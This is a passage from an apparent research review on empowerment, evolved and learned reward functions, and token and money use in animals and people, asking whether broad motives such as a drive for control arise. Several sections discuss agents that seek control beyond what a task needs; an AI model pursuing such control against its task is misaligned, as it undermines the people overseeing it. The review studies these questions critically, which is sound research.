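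A first proof concerning rewards came from research on assistants. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, consider an AI assistant that doesn't know what a person wants and tries to increase that person's effective empowerment. They prove that the person's average reward J has a floor:

$$J \;\ge\; \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

In this formula, $\mathcal{E}$ is the discounted sum over time of the information that each of the person's actions carries about later states. The person usually chooses better actions over worse ones, and β measures how reliably. The proof assumes a long enough horizon and a world in which every state is reachable. It also assumes that each reward function divides a fixed total among the states, with every division equally likely, so no state has a higher expected reward than any other.

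They also tested the idea in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, with a simulated human partner. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with the empowering assistant, 69 with one that acted randomly, and 39 with one that tried to infer the partner's reward. The empowering assistant also did best in the other two kitchens. This is encouraging, but the partner always wanted to get dishes cooked, so the experiment shows that an assistant can help without knowing one reward, not that empowerment can replace many.

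Ji and colleagues prove a result that is closer to the question of many rewards. A learner arrives at state s with a repertoire of skills, each of which leads to its own mix of future states. Only then does it find out its reward function, which gives each state an independent random reward from a bell curve centred on zero, with the same spread for every state. The learner picks the skill that does best under these rewards. If J(s) is its average result over all reward functions, then

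$$J(s) \;\ge\; \frac{I(Z; S_+ \mid s)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.8$$

where Z is the skill, $S_+$ is a future state at a random later time, and I is the information between them, measured with natural logarithms. For the best possible repertoire, I is the potential empowerment of s. Each bit of it then guarantees an average reward of about 0.34.

The first step of the proof compares any one skill with the average of the whole repertoire. Both have an expected reward of zero before the rewards are known. Once they are known, the learner can choose the better of the two, which gives an average reward of half the gap between them. The second step shows that these gaps must be large when empowerment is high, because a future state can carry a lot of information about the skill only if different skills lead to clearly different futures.

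The theorem's lower bound is often far below the true value. In this theorem, the variance of the rewards equals the number of states. If we count only end states, a learner that can reach either of two with certainty averages a reward of 0.80, while the theorem guarantees 0.34. With twenty end states, the learner averages about 8.4 and the theorem guarantees 1.5. Ji and colleagues also report that the bound is most informative when an agent has strong control over a small number of outcomes.

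The theorem applies to learners like the one at the junction, which finds out its task late, so it doesn't imply that a learner that knows its task in advance should seek out well-connected states.

Ji and colleagues also show what an agent does when potential empowerment is its reward. In a five-by-five grid, the agent starts at the bottom of a hallway that has a key at the top. It can't enter some of the squares without the key. Although it gets no separate reward for reaching the key or the centre of the grid, it fetches the key and then takes it to the centre, where it has the widest choice of distinct skills.

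This agent resembles the key-collecting agent in Keys and Chests, but it values keys only as a means to control. If the keys opened nothing, carrying them would give the agent no new squares to enter, so it would have little reason to pick them up and would probably pass them by in a persistence test. Its general drive is for control, which it would go on seeking even where a task called for something else.

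In larger grids with a wall across the middle, an agent that looks far enough ahead has the most empowerment at the gap in the wall. Ji and colleagues explain this through the time an agent saves by committing to a skill. At the hub, a learner that picks an exit at random on each attempt needs three attempts on average to reach A, while one that commits to the right exit needs one. The logarithm of that ratio, log₂ 3, is the hub's empowerment. They prove that potential empowerment always equals the average saving, measured this way, for the best repertoire of skills.

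### When more empowerment means less reward

The theorem gives a floor, and a state with a higher floor can still have a lower value. Suppose state X leads to two end states, and the learner always reaches the one it aims at. State Y leads to three. There the learner reaches its target 80% of the time and lands on each of the other two 10% of the time. X has an empowerment of 1 bit. For Y, we subtract the uncertainty that chance adds:

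$$\log_2 3 - \big[\,0.8\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.8} + 2 \times 0.1\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.1}\,\big] = 1.585 - 0.922 \approx 0.66 \text{ bits}$$

Now give every end state an independent reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and let the learner see the rewards before it aims. At X it gets the better of two, which is 2/3 on average, or 0.667. At Y it aims at the best of three, which averages 0.75. The three rewards add up to 1.5 on average, so the other two make up the remaining 0.75 between them. The expected return is

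$$0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.675$$

Y is slightly better, although X has 50% more empowerment. This is because mistakes reduce information more than they reduce reward. A miss makes it hard to tell what the learner was aiming at, but the state it ends in still earns some reward.

In this example, the two measures disagree only when the accuracy at Y is between about 78% and 90%. X is better on both below that range, and Y is better on both above it. The published version of the example has an accuracy of 77%, but Y is better there because the spread of the rewards grows with the number of end states. With uniform rewards on one scale, X would be slightly better. A counterexample therefore can't show how often empowerment misranks states in practice, because that depends on the actual rewards.

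One possible remedy is to count goals directly. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure of human power that starts from the probability V(g) with which a person could achieve each possible goal g:

$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V(g)^{\zeta}$$

With ζ = 1 and one goal per end state, X scores 1 bit and Y scores log₂ 2.4, or 1.26, so the ranking is correct. Heitzig and Potham prefer a ζ above 1 because it favours reliable control over a choice among gambles. But with ζ = 2, Y drops to 0.94 and the ranking is wrong again. Returning to ζ = 1 doesn't always fix this. At 70% accuracy, Y scores 1.07, still above X, but its expected return is only 0.64. This fits Tarsney's result that no single ranking by power works for every agent.

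The guarantee does not hold in continuous worlds. Suppose a robot arm can stop at any of a million distinct positions within one millimetre, which gives it about 20 bits of empowerment. If reward changes smoothly with position, by at most 1 per metre, the rewards at the best and worst of those positions differ by no more than 0.001. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment can grow without limit in this way while the choice of skill makes almost no difference to reward.

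The remaining failure occurs when rewards favour some states or vary together, and the junction example includes both cases. When most tasks reward L, empowerment still favours the hub, by 1.58 bits to 0. A hundred end states that always give the same reward as one another still amount to 6.6 bits of empowerment. Ji and colleagues show that for uneven rewards the floor is proportional to how much the rewards vary in their least variable direction, so it is zero if they do not vary in that direction.

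Real tasks often involve giving up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them far fewer options for holidays. An assistant that maximised the couple's empowerment might hinder them from having one.

In *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019) found the same conflict when they added empowerment to ordinary task rewards. In their grid world, the goal was in a corner, while empowerment was highest in open areas far from it. In simulated robots, adding empowerment sped up early learning on several tasks, including humanoid walking. But the method didn't consistently outperform a standard algorithm without the empowerment bonus, and they suggest that some tasks reward states with low empowerment.

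### What empowered agents do

Until recently, researchers could study empowerment-seeking mostly in small worlds. Even in a 25-square grid with five actions, a learner can have up to 5²⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁷) distinct skills. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, estimate empowerment with neural networks instead. A skill policy receives a random code and learns to behave differently for each one. A classifier predicts the code from the state where the skill started and a state it reached later. Better predictions mean that later states carry more information about the skill, so the classifier's performance gives a lower bound on the empowerment of the starting state. Another policy learns to reach states where this estimate is high. In each episode, this second policy acts first, and then a randomly chosen skill takes over from the state it reached.

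They tried this in Craftax-Classic, a survival game similar to Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie. The agents received no reward for achievements but unlocked 7 to 8 of them per episode. The best earlier methods that explore without task rewards reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The agents gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. They also dodged or killed enemies, as expected, since an agent can't control anything once it dies. Early in training, some built shelters out of plants and tables.

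For comparison, the researchers trained an agent with a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. It learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting. The study is the best evidence so far that one broad objective can replace several narrow ones, since a single reward produced gathering, toolmaking and self-defence.

However, part of this result came from the researchers' choice of what the classifier could see. In Craftax-Classic, it saw only the twelve numbers in the agent's inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because full control over health would include skill at lowering it. An agent whose empowerment consists of control over its inventory will naturally gather resources. The same kind of choice changed the behaviour of a simulated four-legged robot. It walked to the centre of its arena when every part of the state counted towards empowerment, but when only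 the position of a ball counted, it went to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions. "A drive for control" is therefore an incomplete description of a motive unless it specifies what the learner wants to control.

Higher empowerment estimates also did not always go with richer behaviour. In one variant of Craftax-Classic training, agents unlocked more than nine achievements, but the numbers they were maximising no longer estimated empowerment. In the robot arena, a more flexible classifier produced higher estimates while the robot covered less ground. Because of the millimetre problem, the method needed added noise in the continuous settings to keep the classifier from identifying the skill from tiny movements.

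In all of these experiments, the researchers chose empowerment as the objective. The results therefore show what a drive for control would do for a learner that had one, but give no evidence that a learner trained on many specific rewards would develop it. Empowerment takes only a line to define, but estimating it took several networks and about a billion steps of experience. A liking for coins would give the coin learner most of the same benefit in the town, and requires only the ability to recognise a coin. Compression could therefore favour a simple stand-in for control, such as money, over control itself.

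Salge and colleagues suggested a more direct test of whether control-seeking forms unprompted. Researchers would evolve simulated agents for some other objective and check whether the agents' empowerment rises over the generations. A rise alone wouldn't show that the agents seek control, because better sensors and limbs would also increase their empowerment. To test for a drive, researchers would also have to offer the evolved agents extra control that didn't help with the objective, and see whether they gave anything up to get it.

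## Reward functions selected across many environments

The test proposed by Salge and colleagues assumes that selection could breed a motive into simulated agents. The agents would have to inherit that motive through some part of their design, most obviously the reward function. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) presents the optimal reward framework as a search for the best reward function.

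Take a learner A, a set $\mathcal{R}_A$ of reward functions it could have, and a distribution P over environments. For each candidate r, A starts from scratch in an environment E drawn from P, spends its life learning to collect as much of r as it can, and leaves behind a history h. A fitness function F scores that history, for instance by counting meals. In the notation that Singh and colleagues used in 2010, the optimal reward function is

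$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

The learner receives only the reward r, and only the outer search uses the fitness function F. If the set of candidate reward functions includes fitness itself (for example, a reward of 1 for each meal), the selected reward function can't do worse than rewarding fitness directly. It may do better, because rewarding something other than meals can lead a learner to more meals.

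Singh, Lewis and Barto tested whether selected rewards capture what environments share and leave the local details to learning. Their first task resembles the coin town, with water in place of coins. The agent lives in a 6×6 grid divided into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differ between environments. Fitness rises by 1 for every step on which the agent isn't hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and thirst soon returns after a drink. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each with one number for every combination of hunger and thirst. The best gave a hungry agent −0.05 when it was thirsty and −0.01 when it wasn't. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on hunger included some penalty for thirst.

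Selection had therefore made a means to an end rewarding in itself. Penalties close to 0.04 worked best, but most others didn't help. Some reward functions made quenched thirst so attractive that agents kept their thirst quenched and ate too little.

### Opening boxes with nothing in them

The second test uses the same grid with boxes in two of the four corners, which gives six possible environments. A closed box normally contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent must eat during that step, before the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step, or after ten steps on average. The walk between the boxes takes fewer than ten steps on average, so the best plan is to go back and forth between them. Each meal adds 1 to fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step.

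The agents used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each situation. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each consisting of seven numbers, one for each feasible combination of hunger and box positions. They averaged fitness over 200 sampled environments and ran two versions of the experiment. In one, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the other, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so nothing an agent did in the first half of its life could raise its fitness. The best reward functions they found were these:

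| Agent | Boxes | Food throughout | Food in second half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated | both open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Satiated | one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry | one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry | one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry | both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

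A box is half-open only just after the agent opens it, so the two half-open rows give the reward for opening boxes. When food is available throughout, opening a box earns a positive reward even before the agent eats. When food is available only in the second half, every reward for a hungry agent is negative, but opening a box is still 0.04 better than leaving it alone. Only such differences matter, because adding a constant to every reward wouldn't change which behaviour is best. In both versions, a meal also brings more reward when the other box is already open, which encourages the agent to run between the two boxes.

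Agents with the second reward function spent the first half of their lives, when there was no food, opening boxes and learning the way between them. Once food appeared at step 10,000, they ate at a nearly constant rate. Agents with the best purely fitness-based reward had to start learning at that point, and most ended up staying beside one box, waiting for it to close.

Even that fitness-based reward encouraged the agent to explore. It gave 0.5 for being satiated and −0.01 for being hungry. The agent's table of estimates starts near zero, so a small penalty on every hungry step makes the actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't. A reward with zero in place of the penalty lacks this effect and did far worse.

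Opening empty boxes for 10,000 steps is weaker evidence of a drive than the persistence test suggests, because a period with food always followed the empty one, and the search favoured opening boxes for that reason. A stricter test would leave the boxes empty permanently. An agent with this reward function would presumably keep opening them, since its reward for doing so never changes.

The reward function favours opening boxes over visiting particular places because the boxes' locations vary between environments. Each corner holds a box in three of the six environments, so a reward for visiting one corner would mislead half the agents, while a reward for opening boxes suits all of them. However, the search could not have selected a reward for visiting corners, because Singh and colleagues left the agent's location out of all 54,000 candidate reward functions to keep the search manageable.

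Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed this restriction in the task with food and water by using genetic programming, which breeds small computer programs and keeps those that do well. Programs given only hunger and thirst as inputs beat the reward function from the exhaustive search, which could use only preset values. Adding the agent's coordinates improved the result slightly, perhaps because food and water are always in corners. Adding two or four inputs of random numbers slowed the search only a little. Selection can evidently pick out relevant features from among irrelevant ones, at least when there are fewer than ten of them.

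### Why a limited learner gains

In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, a bird forages in a 3×3 grid made up of three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm until reaching it. The bird plans with a model learned from experience, but the model uses only what the bird currently observes, so it can't take into account which corridors the bird has just found empty.

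The candidate reward functions had two adjustable weights:

$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Here $\phi_F$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. The second term rewards actions the bird has not taken there recently. It is 0 for an action repeated immediately, 0.9 after ten steps and 0.99 after a hundred.

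The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for neglected actions. Over 10,000 steps, birds with these weights ate 409 worms on average. Birds that moved at random ate 60.5, and birds rewarded only for eating ate 1.1. The birds rewarded only for eating got stuck because their model led them to expect worms where they had found them before.

A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked and could plan without limit wouldn't need the extra taste. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, claimed that well-designed internal rewards can improve the performance of limited agents, and Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, set out the argument in detail. Write J(r, θ) for the expected fitness of learner θ with reward r, and $r_F$ for a reward that simply equals fitness. As long as $r_F$ is among the candidates, the gain from choosing another reward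 is

$$\max_{r} J(r,\theta) - J(r_F,\theta) \;\ge\; 0$$

If the learner already finds the best possible behaviour when fitness is its reward, no other reward can improve on that behaviour, so the gain is zero.

Sorg varied the size of the shortfall in a version of the worm task where the bird can see the worm from anywhere, so planning a route to it takes at most eight steps of lookahead. The taste for neglected actions could help birds that planned one to seven steps ahead. It didn't help birds that planned eight or more, and it can't help a bird that doesn't plan at all, because that bird acts at random whatever its reward.

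A short life is also a limitation. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait task, a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish is worth 1, but to catch a fish the agent must carry a worm across the grid without eating it. For agents that live 26,000 steps or more, the best reward function rewards eating fish and penalises eating worms. For lives of about 12,000 to 25,000 steps, it rewards eating worms and heavily penalises eating fish, although each fish is worth 25 worms to the designer. These agents have time to learn to fish but not enough left to benefit from it, so they do better if they never learn.

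The grid and the value of the food are the same in both cases, so a selected reward function reflects the learner's limits as well as its environments. A motive that served one learner well could harm another that lives longer or plans further ahead.

Sorg takes an example of a broad human motive from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. Many people are afraid of snakes even after learning that a particular snake is harmless. In this account, evolution made people afraid of snakes in general because they are poor at telling snakes apart and a mistake can kill. The broad fear takes the place of many narrow ones because people can't reliably recognise which snakes are dangerous, not because a list of dangerous species would take up too much room.

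According to Singh and colleagues, a simple reward for eating would be enough in the boxes task if agents lived long enough, in an unchanging environment, to learn the best policy. Even then, a reward that speeds up learning could increase fitness, because fitness is measured over the agent's whole life, including the early period when it performs poorly.

They also contrast their rewards with *shaping rewards*, which engineers add to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Adding a shaping reward is equivalent to starting the learner with different value estimates, which further experience gradually overwrites. A shaping reward for opening boxes would have helped only if its effect had lasted through the 10,000 steps without food. A selected reward lasts, just as exploration continues to appeal to animals without any further pairing with food.

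### A reward function that remembers

Exhaustive search doesn't scale, as *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* points out, and a table of seven numbers can't express much. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the table with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory. At every step, the network takes in the agent's whole life so far, including the task rewards, and outputs a reward. The outer search adjusts the network's weights, η.

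Each life begins with a new task and an agent whose policy weights θ are random. The agent acts and updates θ to collect more of the network's reward, never the task reward directly. After several such updates, the outer loop works out how a small change in η would have altered θ, and what that would have done to the task reward:

$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G^{\text{life}}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;\nabla_\eta\theta\,\right]$$

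The rightmost factor is the effect of the reward network on the policy's weights. The middle factor is the effect of those weights on the probability of the chosen action, and $G^{\text{life}}$ is the task reward over the rest of the agent's life. Following this *meta-gradient* raises the total task reward over the agent's life. Tracing the reward network's effect through thousands of updates isn't feasible, so a second network estimates the reward still to come. When a life ends, only the reward network carries over to the next agent.

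In a task called Empty Rooms, an invisible goal stays in one place for an agent's life of 200 episodes, then moves for the next agent. The trained network rewarded agents for going to places they hadn't visited. Once an agent had found the goal, the network rewarded returning there and stopped encouraging exploration. New agents learned faster with this reward than with the task reward alone or with a standard bonus for rarely visited states. The standard bonus kept drawing agents away from a goal they had already found.

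Zheng and colleagues' result is better evidence than the worm task that selection across environments can produce curiosity, because they didn't give the search a measure of novelty to weight. The network had to infer from the history which places were new. But the resulting curiosity stops when it is no longer useful, which makes it more like an instrumental strategy than a general drive, even though it is part of the reward function.

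The reward for opening boxes couldn't stop in this way, because seven numbers for the current state can't record whether the boxes have held food lately. Zheng and colleagues also trained reward networks that received only the current step, which performed worse than networks with the full history. Selection may therefore produce a persistent drive when the reward function is too simple to represent the circumstances in which the drive is useful. When the reward function has enough memory, selection can favour a conditional motive instead.

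The rewards learned in the other tasks also closely fitted those tasks. In one, three objects were given new values in each life, with A worth between −1 and 1, B at most 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led agents to try A and C, settle on the better one and avoid B throughout. In another, agents needed a key to open any box. The learned reward led them to fetch it, while agents with only the task reward never learned to open a box. In a third, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the network began to penalise the object the agent currently preferred, so that preference was weaker when the values changed.

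The learned rewards also carried over to new kinds of learners. Zheng and colleagues reversed the agents' controls, gave them diagonal moves, and replaced their learning algorithm with Q-learning, and the same reward network still trained them successfully. For comparison, they trained a recurrent policy across the same tasks using RL², which stores what it learns about exploring in the policy itself. RL² did better with the original controls, since its agents didn't have to relearn how to move each time, but it did poorly when the controls were reversed. Knowledge stored in the reward function therefore takes longer to affect behaviour but depends less on the agent's controls. These experiments didn't test whether the rewards carry over to unfamiliar tasks, because the new agents faced the same kinds of tasks as the old ones.

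### Selection by birth and death

Each of these searches looked for the best reward it could find, whereas natural selection only requires that a lineage keep reproducing. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, simulated this process. Their agents push themselves around a walled arena and eat food by touching it. Eating raises an agent's energy, while moving and simply staying alive lower it. Agents with more energy have more children and are less likely to die. Each child starts with an untrained network and a slightly mutated copy of its parent's reward function:

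$$r = w_{\text{food}}\,n + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,|a|$$

where n is the number of items eaten on that step and |a| is the force of the push. Both weights started near zero and could range from −10 to 10.

After 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was positive almost everywhere in all five runs, and mostly above 4. The weight for motor action was slightly negative in three runs, as one would expect when effort uses energy, but strongly positive in the other two.

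Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a reward for exertion gets newborns moving before they have found any food, although it wastes energy in adults that already know how to forage. This reward can easily dominate the total. Agents ate about once every 1,000 steps, so even a food weight of 10 yields about 0.01 per step on average, while pushing at full force with an action weight of 1 yields about 1.1. An agent with those weights could still learn to steer towards food, because exertion is equally rewarding in every direction.

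The evolved weights depended on conditions in the arena. Where food was densest, neither weight evolved much, probably because almost any agent could survive. When the food supply moved from corner to corner, the action weight was mostly negative in all five runs. When Kanagawa and Doya added poisonous food with its own reward weight, that weight was positive in most runs, although eating the poison reduced an agent's energy. In their interpretation, selection keeps the most important reward stable and lets the others vary widely. A broad motive in an evolved agent therefore doesn't prove that the motive helped its ancestors, because it may have survived only by not harming them enough to die out.

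If exertion helps the young and burdens adults, an agent might do best with rewards that change with age. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, evolved such schedules. The schedules add three bonuses to the task reward: *agency*, for any action that changes the agent's position, direction or load; *novelty*, which shrinks each time the agent revisits a state; and *reactivity*, for being close to the goal. Each bonus has a separate weight at each of five points in training. Four evolutionary algorithms searched for the best fifteen weights on two small tasks with keys and doors. In every case, the best schedule began with novelty as the largest bonus, although the order based on human development would begin with agency.

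It isn't clear that the schedules helped. On the first task, the best one scored 0.744 over ten training runs, compared with 0.668 for the task reward alone, a gap of only about one and a half standard errors. On the second task, the best schedule scored 0.902 against 0.871, and two of the other three scored only 0.266. None of the searches on this task improved on its first batch of candidates. The four algorithms also ended with only two distinct schedules, which makes their agreement on novelty less impressive. Because each task had its own search, the results don't show which motives would work on both.

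### How much the search spaces decided

Except for Zheng and colleagues' reward networks and Niekum's evolved programs, the searches could only set weights on features that researchers had already chosen. Singh and colleagues included the preference for neglected actions because they expected systematic exploration to help the bird. The search gave this preference nearly seven times the weight of eating. This is evidence that selection will rely heavily on a broad motive when one is available, but we can infer little from it about how often selection would produce one unaided.

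The environments were just as limited. An agent in the boxes task faced one of six layouts, and the researchers scored reward functions on the same six layouts they had used to choose them. It is unknown whether agents that like opening boxes would also open drawers or turn over stones. Their liking is general in that it works in every corner of the grid, but it is much narrower than a liking for manipulating objects.

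The experiments also support compression only indirectly. None of them penalised a reward function for being long. A list of rewarded corners would do worse than a reward for opening boxes because it is wrong in half the environments, not because it is longer. Variety in the environments and limits in the learner together favoured a broad motive, and in the boxes task the reward function was also too small to hold much else. If the reward function could recognise which of the six layouts it was in, it could hold six separate entries, each rewarding the right two corners, and the search would not penalise the extra length.

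## General and specific motives in animals and people

In the simulated evolution of rewards, an agent started life with its motives already in place. The American psychologist Clark Hull thought that animals build their broad motives within a single lifetime. In his theory, which Singh and colleagues summarise, every animal starts with a few *primary drives*, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. These drives respond to bodily needs, and any behaviour that reduces one becomes more likely. Everything else the animal wants becomes appealing because it predicts relief from a primary drive, a process called *secondary reinforcement*.

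This is the compression idea applied to one lifetime. An animal that has found food, water and mates by looking around corners has satisfied several drives with the same habit, so it should come to like the habit itself. The theory also implies that this liking should appear late, after many pairings with food and the other rewards, and fade if the pairings stop.

### Why curiosity didn't fit

Harlow's monkeys, which worked at puzzles for no outside reward, were one of several cases that were hard to explain. Under some conditions, hungry rats explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach new places. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Baldassarre also cites a 1955 experiment by Kish, in which animals learned a response that only turned on a light.

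None of these results alone refutes Hull. The rats gave up food or put up with pain to explore, which is close to a sacrifice test, but a strong enough secondary reinforcer could have the same effect. It is harder for Hull's theory to explain why children explore almost from birth, and why the general appeal of exploring doesn't fade without further pairing, as a secondary reinforcer's would. Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who studied curiosity, concluded that it seemed "less and less likely" that exploration derived from hunger, fear and the other bodily drives.

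Researchers agreed that exploring helps animals find food and escape predators, but they disagreed about whether an animal likes exploring because it has brought benefits in that animal's own life. If the liking comes before the benefits and survives without them, the animal's own experience can't explain it, but its ancestors' experience can. Singh and colleagues therefore treat curiosity as a primary reward, built in by evolution as hunger is. Curiosity can then produce secondary rewards, so that a door that often leads to new rooms becomes attractive too.

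On this account, any compression took place over generations. Curiosity helped many of an animal's ancestors find food and escape danger, and the animal inherits only the taste for exploring. The evidence shows that this taste is largely inborn, but not that evolution favoured it because it was shorter to specify than a list of narrower tastes.

### Tokens that buy more than one thing

Learning within an animal's lifetime provides a better candidate for a general motive. In 1953 the behaviourist B. F. Skinner argued that a stimulus paired with many different primary rewards becomes a *generalised reinforcer*. Its power does not depend on the animal lacking any particular one of those rewards. He applied the idea to money.

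"No longer depends" could mean two things. Suppose an animal has six needs, each of which is pressing 30% of the time, independently of the others. A token that buys only food is worth working for 30% of the time. A token that buys relief from all six is worth working for whenever at least one need is pressing:

$$1 - 0.7^6 \approx 0.88$$

This animal would seem to want tokens almost all the time, but it would want them for a particular need each time, which is an instrumental strategy. Skinner's claim is stronger, because it implies that tokens should keep their appeal during the other 12% of the time, when the animal needs nothing. Tokens would be the object of a general drive only if they did.

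In the classic token experiments at Yale, John Wolfe taught six young chimpanzees to put poker chips into a slot machine that dispensed grapes. *Payday for Primates* (Natural History, 1947) describes the experiments. The chimpanzees worked for chips as readily as for grapes. A male called Moos collected 185 chips in ten minutes by lifting an eighteen-pound handle. When he started with 30 chips, he lifted it only 13 times, which suggests that he was building up a supply to spend.

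The chimpanzees did no work for brass slugs, which fitted the slot but produced nothing. This result doesn't show whether a liking for tokens persists after the rewards stop, because the slugs had never produced any. The chips were not generalised reinforcers, since each colour was exchanged for a particular reward. A white chip could be exchanged for one grape, a blue chip for two, a red chip for water, and a yellow chip for a ride home on the experimenter's back. Thirsty chimpanzees chose red chips over white or blue ones.

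The same article describes a capuchin monkey called Trader, who learned a similar system of coloured chips. He sometimes handed in chips for bread, which he wouldn't eat, and others that got him nothing. He usually did this after eating a lot of his favourite food. The article attributes this to a love of making deals. Boredom would explain it equally well, and the evidence comes from only one monkey.

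Pigeons provide a much better test. DeFulio et al. (2014) were the first to show that tokens can keep working as generalised reinforcers in animals other than humans. Andrade and Hackenberg (2017), in *Substitution Effects in a Generalized Token Economy with Pigeons*, then studied four of the same birds. The tokens were small lights, which the pigeons earned by pecking keys. Green tokens could be exchanged for food, red ones for water, and white ones for either. At first the pigeons had to get all their food and water in daily 90-minute sessions. When every token took five pecks to earn, three of the four birds preferred white.

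The white tokens worked as a currency. Pigeons could earn them by pecking on either side of the chamber. When Andrade and Hackenberg raised the requirement for all tokens on the food side to 50 pecks, or 100 for one bird, the pigeons earned white tokens on the water side, where each still took five pecks, and exchanged most of them for food.

Andrade and Hackenberg then made food and water freely available outside the sessions, and the average number of tokens the pigeons earned per session fell from 236 to 44. In other phases, the pigeons could still earn tokens but could no longer exchange them. They almost stopped earning them within a few sessions, whether or not they had free food and water outside the sessions. The tokens had not gained a lasting value of their own, even though the pigeons had exchanged them for both food and water for years.

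Even the 44 tokens are weak evidence that the birds liked tokens. When Andrade and Hackenberg removed the lights but pecking still led to food and water, the birds responded at 78% of the previous rate. They seem to have been working mainly for the food, although other signals that food was near remained and may have taken over the tokens' role.

One would expect this if the appeal of tokens came from a learned value estimate, which further experience corrects. It counts against the stronger reading of Skinner, at least for tokens that buy two things. An animal might respond differently to a token that buys hundreds of things, since it would rarely find the token useless.

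No animal has a token that works as generally as money. Beran and Parrish (2021), in *Non-human primate token use shows possibilities but also limitations*, point out that people save money, add up different denominations, and spend it with strangers on things they have never bought before. Non-human primates struggle even to add up token values. In one experiment the paper reviews, ten capuchins chose between one token worth three pieces of food and a set of one to five tokens worth one piece each. Four monkeys chose whichever option bought the most food. Another four preferred the high-value token even to four or five of the others, and two preferred the larger set even when it was worth less. So six of the ten gave up food by choosing based on a feature of the tokens rather than their total value. This counts as a sacrifice, but poor arithmetic explains it better than an attachment to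 the tokens does.

### Money as a tool and as a drug

People seem to want money. Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, ask why, given that money is only about 3,000 years old and evolution has had no time to produce an instinct for it. One answer, which they call Tool Theory, is that people want money only for what it buys. The other, Drug Theory, is that money also excites motives that evolved for something else, much as saccharin satisfies a taste for sugar without providing nourishment.

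Tool Theory treats the pursuit of money as an instrumental strategy, while Drug Theory allows for something more like a general drive. Lea and Webley count Skinner's account as a drug theory because in it tokens work by association, not because the animal understands what they are for. They also classify *functional autonomy* as a drug theory. This is the psychologist Gordon Allport's term for a motive that grows out of older motives and then continues without them. The pigeon results show that a motive formed by association need not become autonomous.

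The persistence test can be applied to money whenever a currency becomes worthless, which has happened many times. People lose interest in such a currency very quickly, as Tool Theory predicts. Lea and Webley add that the loss is rarely total, and that stories of people clinging to dead currencies are common. But these are anecdotes, and people give up almost nothing by keeping a few old coins. During the long inflations in Latin America and Africa, people who lost interest in their own currency were still keen to get dollars. Their interest in money carried over to a new currency, but dollars were still useful, so this isn't evidence of persistence. Misers are a better example, because they want money without wanting to spend it. However, clinical studies link miserliness to obsessive-compulsive disorder, so it may be a poor guide to how most people feel about money.

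Lea and Webley have stronger evidence from money that can still be spent. If prices rise by 5%, a worker whose pay rises by 3% can buy less than before, yet may feel better off. Economists call this *money illusion*, and both experiments and surveys have found it. The worker is responding to the amount of money, although only its purchasing power matters.

They also cite a brain-imaging study as evidence against Tool Theory. In the study, immediate monetary rewards activated regions associated with immediate reward, even though the rewards were vouchers for an online bookshop and the books would take days to arrive. This is weak evidence, because a value function would also respond when the voucher arrives rather than when the book does, even in someone who would lose all interest in vouchers if the bookshop closed.

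Young adults in Britain told researchers that it wasn't appropriate to give money to their mothers, even though the recipient can buy whatever they like with it. People often find a book token more acceptable as a gift, though it buys less. To explain this, Lea and Webley propose that humans have an instinct for trade, which grew out of exchanging favours with people outside the family. In their account, money excites this instinct, so giving it to a close relative makes a gift feel like a payment. They also suggest that money draws on children's instinct to play with small objects.

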